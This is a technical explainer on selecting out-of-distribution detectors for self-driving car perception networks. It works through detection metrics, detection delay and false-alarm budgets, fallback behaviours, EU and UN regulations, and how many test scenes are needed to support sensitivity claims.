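# Choosing out-of-distribution detectors for autonomous vehicles: speed, computing cost and detection quality

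## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a self-driving vehicle

An out-of-distribution detector is software that monitors the camera images going into a vehicle's perception network, the neural network whose output the vehicle acts on. It raises an alarm when those images differ from the network's training images. Engineers add one because a neural network produces an output for any image, including images unlike anything in its training set, and a wrong output can look just like a right one.

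In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained DAVE-II, an NVIDIA network that turns camera images into steering commands, on scenes with limited rain and dim light in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car steered correctly on a straight road when rain and brightness were within the training range. When they set precipitation to 60%, above that range, the steering commands went wrong and the car hit a side wall. In another run, the car steered accurately for ten seconds, until brightness jumped from 20% to 50% and the steering commands became wrong.

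An emergency brake can fail in the same way. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to estimate the distance to a stopped car ahead, using images from the CARLA simulator with the precipitation setting between 0 and 20. Its average error on test images was 0.56 m. In a run where the setting passed 20, the error grew to almost 11 m, the brake controller used the wrong distance, and the car hit the stopped car. The crash was entirely a perception failure, because rain in that simulation changes only how the images look and doesn't affect the car's physical behaviour.

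### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Rain, darkness and a dirty lens change how a scene looks but not its contents, which researchers call covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in the contents, such as a kind of object absent from the training set.

Being out of distribution is not quite the same as being outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show the difference. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car developed for Europe. The network may also have failed to learn a rare European sign because too few training images contained one, even though that sign is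 within the domain. A map or a weather report could show that the car had left its design domain, but neither would help with the rare sign.

Nobody can specify the distribution of all possible road images, so experimenters define "out-of-distribution" using a condition they control. Cai and Koutsoukos treat a run as out-of-distribution once precipitation exceeds 20. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because an image at 21 looks almost the same as one at 19 and the network may handle both well. Every score in this field depends partly on a choice like this.

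Whether an input is out of distribution is also a weak indicator of whether the network is about to make a mistake. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for the network's errors, since a network can cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Even an error need not endanger the vehicle. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated cart balancing a pole. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object-detection networks only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them on another dataset in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of them, YOLO11m, did as well in fog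 as on clear days (0.688 against 0.682 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1), but fell to 0.317 at night. An OOD detector would have been correct to raise an alarm in both fog and darkness, since the training scenes included neither, but the alarm would have been useful mainly at night.

### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

Using the perception network's own confidence takes less computing than running a separate detector. Some networks, such as DAVE-II, output a steering value with no confidence attached. Networks that sort images into classes do give a confidence with each answer, but it reflects which of the known labels fits best, and an image can fit one of them well without belonging to the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to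 tell cats from dogs that is shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the network will label it with high confidence. The opposite error occurs when an ordinary in-distribution image is ambiguous and gets low confidence.

The tests by Mahin and colleagues show how this plays out on the road. They measured calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right, by grouping the boxes a network draws around objects according to confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. For the small network YOLOv8n the average gap was 0.016 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its confidence was, if anything, slightly more honest in the dark. Over the same change the share of buses it found fell from 49% to 9%, or 5 of the 57 in the night images. The two results are compatible because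 the calibration measure covers only the boxes that the network draws. A bus that it misses has no box and therefore no confidence to inspect. (The night images came from a different dataset, so more than the light had changed.)

For two other designs, the confidence itself got worse at night, with the gap rising from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. A single confidence cut-off also doesn't suit all weather. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a limit of 20% for missed objects and found that a single cut-off for all conditions exceeded it in fog, while separate cut-offs for each kind of weather stayed within it.

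### From image to fallback controller

Most detectors therefore produce a score of their own. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual stages. Software shrinks or otherwise prepares the image, a neural network processes it, and a last step turns the network's output into a score for how unusual the image is. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and another part of the vehicle has to act on it.

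In the design by Ramakrishna and colleagues, an encoder network compresses each image into 30 latent variables. The detector uses the five that carry the most information about conditions such as rain and brightness. It compares their values with those from 2,000 in-distribution images held back for calibration, and accumulates the evidence over a window of 20 images. When the total passes the threshold, a decision component switches the steering from DAVE-II to a second controller.

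That second controller was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which steers using information taken directly from the simulator. No real vehicle has this, but one might switch to a controller that relies on radar or lidar, hand over to a human, or slow down and stop. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) used a Duckiebot, a small robot car whose wheels stopped as soon as the detector raised an alarm. The harm done by a false alarm depends on the fallback. Switching to a near-perfect autopilot does almost no harm, but braking hard for no visible reason is dangerous.

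### Counting right and wrong alarms

Each image is either out-of-distribution or not, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. The invented counts below show the four possible outcomes for a test on 1,000 images.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution images | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| In-distribution images | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives | 800 |

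Sensitivity, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector flags: 180 / 200, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution images that it flags: 40 / 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 180 / 220, or 82%. The F1-score combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

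F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.86

F1 depends heavily on the share of test images that are out-of-distribution. If the same detector, with the same 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarm rate, runs on 10,000 images of which only 100 are out-of-distribution, it raises 90 justified alarms and 495 false ones. Precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26. Two F1-scores are therefore comparable only if the tests contained similar shares of out-of-distribution images, and a score from a test with many rainstorms is a poor guide to performance over a month of ordinary driving.

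Cai and Koutsoukos count whole simulated runs, so their worst result, 2 false alarms in 108 in-distribution runs, is a rate per run and should not be compared with a rate per image. Ramakrishna and colleagues define precision and recall correctly in words but swap the two formulas. The swap does not affect their F1-scores, but their sensitivity figures are correct only if they were calculated from the written definitions.

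All these numbers are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but raises more false alarms. At zero the detector flags everything, and Yuhas and colleagues note that their robot then avoids obstacles only because it never moves. To judge the score apart from any threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training images. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the features for dogs and cats overlapped. AUROC is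 useful for comparing designs early on, but it gives weight to thresholds with far too many false alarms for any road vehicle, so a final choice needs the sensitivity and false alarm rate at the threshold the vehicle will use.

### Three times that papers call "latency"

Execution time is the computing time the detector needs for one image. Response time is the time from the image's arrival to the detector's output, so it includes any wait for a processor that other software is using. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change in the scene to the alarm, measured in seconds or frames (successive camera images).

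"Latency" can mean any of them. Ramakrishna and colleagues use it for detection delay, measured in frames. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors that compare a driving model's stated reasoning with its planned path, uses it for the seconds each check takes. The Duckiebot study uses it for the time an image takes to pass through the system, starting from capture.

Confusing execution time with detection delay can lead a designer to spend effort in the wrong place. One of the two detectors that Cai and Koutsoukos built typically ran in 2.2 milliseconds, but its alarm came on average 12 to 21 frames after the rain left the training range, depending on the settings, because it required several unusual images in a row. At their 20 frames a second, that is about 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 100 km/h covers about 17 to 29 m in that time and about 6 cm during the computation, so a faster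 processor would have barely shortened the delay.

On the Duckiebot, the balance was reversed. The detector could stop the robot based on a single image, but it ran on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer and typically needed about half a second per image. In 40 runs towards an obstacle, the robot collided five times. In all five, an image captured before the impact scored above the threshold and would count as a true positive, but the result arrived after the robot had hit the obstacle.

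Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, add a missed deadline as a fifth possible outcome to the usual four. The deadline is the latest moment at which the detector's result is still useful. They also note that a detector sharing a processor with the perception network can make that network miss its own deadline. Measuring execution times on an otherwise idle machine does not reveal either problem.

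### Four demands on a detector

Ramakrishna and colleagues set four requirements for a detector. The first is robustness, meaning few false positives and few false negatives, which they measure by F1. The second is minimum sensitivity, meaning that the detector must be adequately sensitive even to the kind of change it detects worst. An average can hide poor performance on one kind of change. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran found that a detector working on colour images of 26 by 26 pixels reached an AUROC of 0.823 for changes in brightness but 0.5, no better than chance, for rain. The third is low computing overhead, since a vehicle's computer has limited memory and processing power. The fourth is an execution time shorter than the sampling period (the interval between images, which they put at typically 50 to 100 milliseconds), because a slower detector must skip images or fall steadily behind.

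These demands can conflict. Adding a separate network for each kind of change may catch changes the system would otherwise miss, but it takes more memory and adds another source of false alarms. Shrinking the images saves time but may erase the raindrops the detector is meant to find. Waiting for more images before raising an alarm can improve F1 with almost no extra computation, but it lengthens the detection delay, which none of the four demands limits.

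## Setting the limits: how much time, how many false alarms

Before looking at any detector, a designer can work out how late an alarm may come and how many false alarms are tolerable. Both limits depend on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and what it does after an alarm. According to Hodge and colleagues, safety engineers usually identify how the whole system could cause harm, work out what each component could contribute to that harm, and set requirements for each component. They put the evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in its stated operating conditions.

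Yuhas and colleagues also begin their design method with requirements. They set the response time, the number of images per second, and an AUROC for detection quality in advance. An AUROC alone is not enough, because it does not limit false alarms at the threshold in use.

### The time available

Suppose an obstacle comes into view just as conditions change, and the perception network misses it. The car now brakes only if the detector raises an alarm. At speed v and braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If d is the sight distance, meaning how far ahead an obstacle first becomes visible, the car can use up the rest of that distance before it has to brake:

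time available = (d − v²/2a) / v

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses 6 m/s² as the maximum deceleration of a vehicle with belted passengers. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) needs 64 m to stop. With a sight distance of 100 m, it has 36 m left, or 1.3 seconds, before it must brake. At 50 km/h it needs only 16 m to stop and has 6.0 seconds before it must brake. The table adds weaker braking and a shorter sight distance.

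| Speed | 100 m sight, 6 m/s² | 100 m sight, 4 m/s² | 50 m sight, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.0 s | 5.5 s | 2.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 2.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | none |

Conditions that should trigger an alarm often also leave less time for it, since fog shortens the sight distance and a wet road makes braking less effective. The 4 m/s² column can apply on a dry road too. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle that reaches the edge of its operational design domain must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", a controlled stop in the safest possible place. During this manoeuvre, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless it has suffered a severe failure.

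The detection delay, the response time and the switch to the fallback must all fit into the time available. A detection delay counted in frames of recorded video leaves out computing time, so a designer has to add the response time for the image that triggers the alarm. The EU regulation allows 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The car already slows during that build-up, so only about half of it is lost, and the brakes use up 0.25 seconds in all. At 100 km/h, this leaves about 1.0 of the 1.3 seconds available. If the response time is 0.1 seconds, the detector has 0.9 seconds to detect the change, or 18 frames at 20 frames a second.

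The rain detector by Cai and Koutsoukos has an average delay of 12 to 21 frames, so it would meet that limit at some settings and miss it at others. Even an average of 18 frames would be too slow, because many individual alarms would come late. The limit should apply to nearly all alarms, say 99%.

A faster detector helps more at higher driving speeds. Yuhas and colleagues calculate that at 100 km/h a car travels 28 m if detection takes one second and 2.8 m if it takes 100 milliseconds. The difference is about 70% of the 36 m available. At 50 km/h the same improvement saves 12.5 m out of 84 m, so a slow city shuttle can use a slower detector on a cheaper computer. A designer can also use the calculation to find the maximum safe speed for a given detector. With one second for detection and response, 0.25 seconds for the brakes and a gentle stop at 4 m/s², a car that can see 100 m ahead should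 not exceed about 85 km/h.

All of this describes a bad case, in which the change and the obstacle arrive together, as when a car leaves a tunnel and meets low sun. If rain builds up over several minutes, the alarm can come long before any obstacle, and a delay of a few seconds may do no harm. The time limit can reasonably be looser for gradual changes than for sudden ones.

### False alarms per hour

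A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. In an hour of nominal driving, it would wrongly flag the other 5%, or 3,600 images, an average of one a second. To raise only one false alarm an hour, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 72,000, or about 0.0014%.

Successive images look alike, so false alarms tend to come in clumps, and one odd shadow may cause dozens of them. The number of separate interruptions is therefore smaller than 3,600, and alarm rules that combine several frames can reduce it further. For this reason, a limit on interruptions per hour is more useful than a limit on flagged images, and it is closer to what passengers and other drivers experience.

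Rare shifts make the problem worse. Let p be the share of images that are truly out-of-distribution, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the share of alarms that are real:

share of real alarms = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, or 72 images (3.6 seconds) in each hour. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate flags 65 of those 72 images and 3,596 of the other 71,928, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real. The table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate and the frequency of out-of-distribution images, with sensitivity held at 90%.

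| False alarm rate | 1 image in 100 is OOD | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

Even if the detector caught every shifted image, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate must be roughly as low as s × p, the sensitivity times the share of images that are out-of-distribution. That is 0.09% when 1 image in 1,000 is out-of-distribution. The designer needs to estimate how often shifts occur on the vehicle's actual routes. A false alarm rate that is acceptable on a foggy mountain road could be far too high in a desert town, where shifts are rarer and nearly every alarm would be false.

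### What an error costs under each fallback

In the example with 1 shifted image in 1,000, the detector flags about 55 ordinary images for each shifted one. If the vehicle reacts the same way to every flag, the detector does more good than harm only when a justified reaction prevents more than about 55 times the harm an unjustified one causes. Whether it does depends mostly on how the vehicle reacts.

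Slowing down in response to a false alarm loses the passengers only a little time. The lower speed also leaves more room for a late alarm. With 100 m of sight and braking at 6 m/s², going from 100 to 80 km/h doubles the time available before braking must begin, from 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. A vehicle can therefore slow down on weak evidence and stop only if the evidence persists. However, slowing down does not repair the perception network, so it is a poor response to a change that leaves the network unable to detect its surroundings.

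If the vehicle can switch to another sensor, such as radar, and drive about as well on it for a while, a false alarm does almost no harm. The second sensor adds hardware costs, and developers must show that it works in conditions where the camera fails. If the same storm degrades both sensors, even a correct alarm only switches the vehicle from one unreliable sensor to another.

Stopping protects against the widest range of failures, but on a false alarm, hard braking can cause a rear-end collision and the stationary car blocks the road needlessly. The EU regulation also bars the vehicle from setting off again until its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A detector that misjudges one street could therefore strand the vehicle there every day.

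Calling a remote operator takes staff time, and the vehicle has to wait. It cannot replace the emergency response, because nobody can assess an unfamiliar scene from a distance within 1.3 seconds. The EU regulation forbids a remote intervention operator to drive the vehicle, but the operator may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still.

Remote help also has limited capacity. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Ten operators can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough. If a storm triples the requests, 750 arrive in the first 15 minutes and the operators answer 300. The next request then has 450 ahead of it and waits more than 20 minutes.

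Waymo's robotaxis had this kind of problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests rose sharply and formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

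Waymo does not attribute the requests to an OOD detector, and it had designed its cars to handle dark signals, so the case is evidence about the fallback and provides little evidence about detectors. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages but could not keep up when a single cause affected many cars at once. An OOD detector that calls for remote help could have the same problem, since a snowstorm reaches a whole fleet within a short time. The average rate of requests per car is then a poor guide to how many operators the fleet needs.

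Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate how many staff would have been enough. One of Waymo's remedies was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. But Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

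### What standards and regulations require

The main standards and regulations do not specify a sensitivity, false alarm rate or detection delay for an OOD detector, but they do require work that such a detector can support.

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for harm that arises when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, describes the standard's goal as reducing the risk of encountering unsafe scenarios that the developers do not know about, which is close to the purpose of an OOD detector. Henriksson also observed that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

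In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document includes recommendations on metrics, measurements and threshold design, but according to ISO's summary, it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The developer still has to choose a threshold and justify it. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, that justification cannot rest on a single metric or a final test report, and should draw on several kinds of evidence, including runtime safeguards and monitoring in operation.

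The EU regulation is binding law and goes further. An automated driving system must recognise the conditions of its operational design domain, detect when one of them no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the domain. The conditions include rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day, road markings and road type. At the domain's boundary, the vehicle must make its controlled stop and warn the operator, if it has one. The manufacturer sets these boundaries. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* reports that an amendment of March 2026 dealt with a different subject, the automated parking of empty cars.

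Tests of a detector should include at least the changes on this list. The list does not require an OOD detector, because a rain sensor, a clock and a map could cover much of it. A vehicle could therefore meet this part of the regulation and still have no protection against unfamiliar images inside the domain, such as the rare road sign.

In June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parts with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July had started a six-month period for objections. The regulation takes effect after that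 period unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through national law. Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of it and may decline, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Both texts leave the numbers to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, says the draft relies on a safety case and prescribes no single performance metric. According to meeting records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative similarly said that both drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The general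 standard is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the accompanying guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they apply that standard, without presuming that any one approach is better than another.

"Monitoring" in these rules mostly means in-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects data from vehicles on the road to check that they remain safe. This can take place long after the event, whereas an OOD detector has to act within seconds. A log of the detector's alarms would still help a manufacturer find out how often shifts really occur, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

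The UN may add to its rules on fallbacks. In October 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper that, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, raised the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support does not arrive. China already has a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a minimum risk manoeuvre when, for example, a human who should take over does not.

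### Deriving a detector's limits from the risk of the whole vehicle

The EU regulation gives one figure for overall risk. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. A designer can translate such a figure into limits for a detector, as in the following example, which uses invented probabilities.

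Suppose the designer allots 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the permitted risk, to shifts that the detector misses. Suppose also that dangerous shifts occur once in 1,000 hours and that one in 1,000 undetected ones kills someone. Without a detector, the risk would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. The detector must cut this to a hundredth, so it needs a sensitivity of 99%. An alarm that arrives after the available time counts as a miss.

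Suppose another tenth is allotted to false alarms. If each one triggers an emergency stop, and one such stop in a million is fatal, the detector is allowed one false alarm in 100 hours, or one in 7.2 million images. If the vehicle slows down instead, and that is a hundred times less dangerous, the limit rises to one false alarm an hour. Changing the fallback therefore relaxes the requirement on the detector a hundredfold in this example.

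The chance that an unnoticed shift does harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on how badly the perception network copes with each condition, which can vary as much as it did between fog and darkness for YOLO11m. Henriksson proposes a measure that accounts for the network's errors, the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of images that the detector lets through, and risk is the network's error rate on those images. As the threshold becomes stricter, coverage falls, and so does risk if the detector is rejecting the right images. A safety engineer who knows the highest tolerable error rate can read from the curve how many images the vehicle would have to reject to achieve it. If it would have to reject one image in five, it would spend too much time in fallback and would need a better perception network or a narrower operational design domain.

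## Testing in ordinary scenes, changed scenes and the weakest condition

Limits on delay and false alarms are useful only if a test can show whether a detector meets them. Testing in separate scenes, each built to expose one kind of failure, shows this more clearly than a single long drive through mixed weather, where many correct alarms in the dark can hide missed ones in the rain.

### A scene for each kind of failure

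Ramakrishna and colleagues built five such scenes in CARLA, each lasting 20 seconds and containing 260 images. In training, precipitation and brightness both ranged from 0 to 50%.

| Scene | Change | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | false alarms |
| Heavy rain | precipitation from 40% to 60% | blindness to rain |
| Bright | brightness from 25% to 60% | blindness to brightness |
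| Rain and brightness | precipitation from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | trouble with several changes at once |
| New road | a road absent from training, with weather in range | blindness to a change nobody listed |

The weather changes two seconds into the scene. Without those two seconds of ordinary images, a detector that flags everything would look perfect, and the tester could not measure the detection delay. The heavy-rain scene starts at 40% precipitation, close to the edge of the training range, which is a harder test for false alarms than a dry road. Nominal scenes should also include the heaviest rain and the darkest evening that the training data cover.

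An alarm in the first two seconds of the combined scene would count as false, although the images are arguably out-of-distribution already. The scene opens with 50% precipitation and 40% brightness. Each value is within its training range, but no training scene had both. Brightness was at most 10% in training scenes with heavy rain, and precipitation was at most 5% in bright ones.

A scene that combines rain with a change in brightness can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity to rain, because a detector that doesn't respond to rain may still respond to the brightness. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity to each kind of change only in the two scenes with a single change. The combined scene is still worth testing because two changes can partly cancel out, as when glare brightens an image that rain has darkened.

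The developers had chosen the detector's latent variables for their response to rain and brightness, so the new road tests a change they had not prepared for. The detector still raised an alarm there, while its separate scores for rain and brightness correctly stayed low.

Li and colleagues selected the image features that best separated ordinary images from one set of unusual ones. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of other unusual sets. Similarly, a developer who tunes a detector on rain and brightness may make it worse at detecting snow or a dirty lens. It is therefore worth holding back at least one kind of change from tuning and testing on it once the design is final. If the developer then adjusts the detector in response to the result, the next test needs a different kind of change that was also held back.

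Test images must also come from different places than the training images. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They kept all images of one runway together when they split their data, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information. Their 79 test runways were in neither the training nor the validation set. The equivalent for a car is to split by street or by drive. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, says a deployment test should also use independent runs, set its thresholds on separate clean data, and measure usable warning time as well as false alarms and misses.

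### Minimum sensitivity

Suppose the test covers k kinds of change, and Sᵢ is the detector's sensitivity to kind i. Its minimum sensitivity is the lowest of these values:

MS = min {Sᵢ ; i = 1, …, k}

The measure comes from multi-class classification, where a program sorts examples into several classes. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite *Evolutionary learning by a sensitivity-accuracy approach for multi-class problems* (Martínez Estudillo, Gutiérrez Peña and colleagues, 2008) for it. That paper judged classifiers by both their accuracy and their lowest success rate on any class. *Sensitivity versus accuracy in multiclass problems using memetic Pareto evolutionary neural networks* (Fernández Caballero, Martínez Estudillo and colleagues, 2010) treated a high overall success rate and a high rate in every class as conflicting goals.

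In that setting, Sᵢ is the fraction of the examples in class i that the program classifies correctly. One dataset in *Weighting efficient accuracy and minimum sensitivity for evolving multi-class classifiers* (Sánchez-Monedero, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2011) has classes of 288, 49 and 288 examples. A classifier that gets both large classes entirely right and the small one entirely wrong has an accuracy of 92% and a minimum sensitivity of zero.

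Minimum sensitivity is slightly different for a detector than for a classifier, because a detector only has to raise an alarm, not name the right class. The detector's version also leaves out nominal images, so a detector that flags every image scores 100%. The score therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

The OOD detector in the runway study, for example, has a hidden blind spot. It checks only four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The table shows the share of images that the detector flagged at the middle level, calculated from their results.

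| Damage | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 100% |
| Fog | 79% |
| Frosted blur | 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% |
| **Mean** | **79%** |
| **Minimum** | **19%** |

The detector also flagged 19% of the undamaged images, so frosted blur did not make an alarm more likely. Yet the blur nearly doubled the share of images the runway network got wrong, from 20% to 39%. The detector examines only four properties, and the blur must have left them mostly within their usual ranges. At the highest severity, the detector flagged 72% of the blurred images, so testing only at that level would have missed most of the problem.

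### Choosing between detectors with uneven scores

A designer comparing several detectors needs a rule for combining each one's scores across conditions. When Yuhas and colleagues searched through image sizes and other settings, they used the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for rain and brightness so that a design could not win by doing well on only one of them. The table compares their detector on 26 by 26 pixel colour images, the one that failed to detect rain, with two hypothetical detectors.

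| Detector | Brightness | Rain | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 × 26 colour | 0.823 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Rival A | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Rival B | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The 26 by 26 detector cannot detect rain at all, yet it has a higher mean score than Rival A. Rival A's harmonic mean is slightly higher than the 26 by 26 detector's, but Rival B has the highest, and it also cannot detect rain. Rival A ranks first only when the detectors are compared by their minimum scores.

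One weak condition lowers the harmonic mean less as the number of conditions grows. A detector with a perfect AUROC for four kinds of change and 0.5 for a fifth still has a harmonic mean of 0.83, partly because a useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0. Replacing each AUROC with 2 × AUROC − 1 fixes this, because a chance-level score becomes zero and makes the harmonic mean zero.

The minimum ignores every condition except the worst. A detector with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 in two conditions gets the same score as one with 0.62 and 0.95. This makes the minimum awkward for an automatic search, whereas the harmonic mean rises when a detector improves in any condition. For the final choice, the minimum works better as a requirement than as a ranking. The designer can reject every detector whose sensitivity falls below the limit in any condition, then compare the rest on false alarms,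 time and average quality.

### How many scenes a test needs

The 260 images of one scene all show the same rainstorm on the same street, so they provide much less evidence than 260 separate scenes. If each scene has m images and the results for any two images in it have correlation ρ, then N images are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, twenty scenes of 260 images, or 5,200 images in all, are worth only about 22. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran their detectors 20 times on each scene. Such repetition shows how stable the results are, but it does not add new rainstorms or new streets.

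One solution is to count scenes instead of images and record whether the alarm came in time in each scene. Another is to keep counting images but calculate the uncertainty by scene. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, did the equivalent for one of their datasets by grouping images by recording. They drew whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculated the score, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which recordings were in the test.

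A detector can have a high miss rate and still miss nothing in a few test scenes. If it misses a share q of changes, its chance of missing none in n independent scenes is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no misses in n scenes can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below that value. The table gives the number of scenes needed for each condition.

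| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 scenes | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Showing that a detector reaches the 99% sensitivity derived in the earlier risk calculation takes about 300 scenes per condition, with no misses. The seven conditions from the EU regulation therefore require about 2,100 scenes. A simulator can produce that many, but filming real snow and fog in so many places would take years. The simulated scenes must also vary in street, traffic and light so that they don't just repeat the same scene.

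The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Showing that a detector raises less than one false alarm per 100 hours takes about 300 hours of varied nominal driving with no false alarms. A 20-second nominal scene without a false alarm shows only that the rate is below about 540 an hour. Nominal testing therefore needs far more driving time than testing for missed changes.

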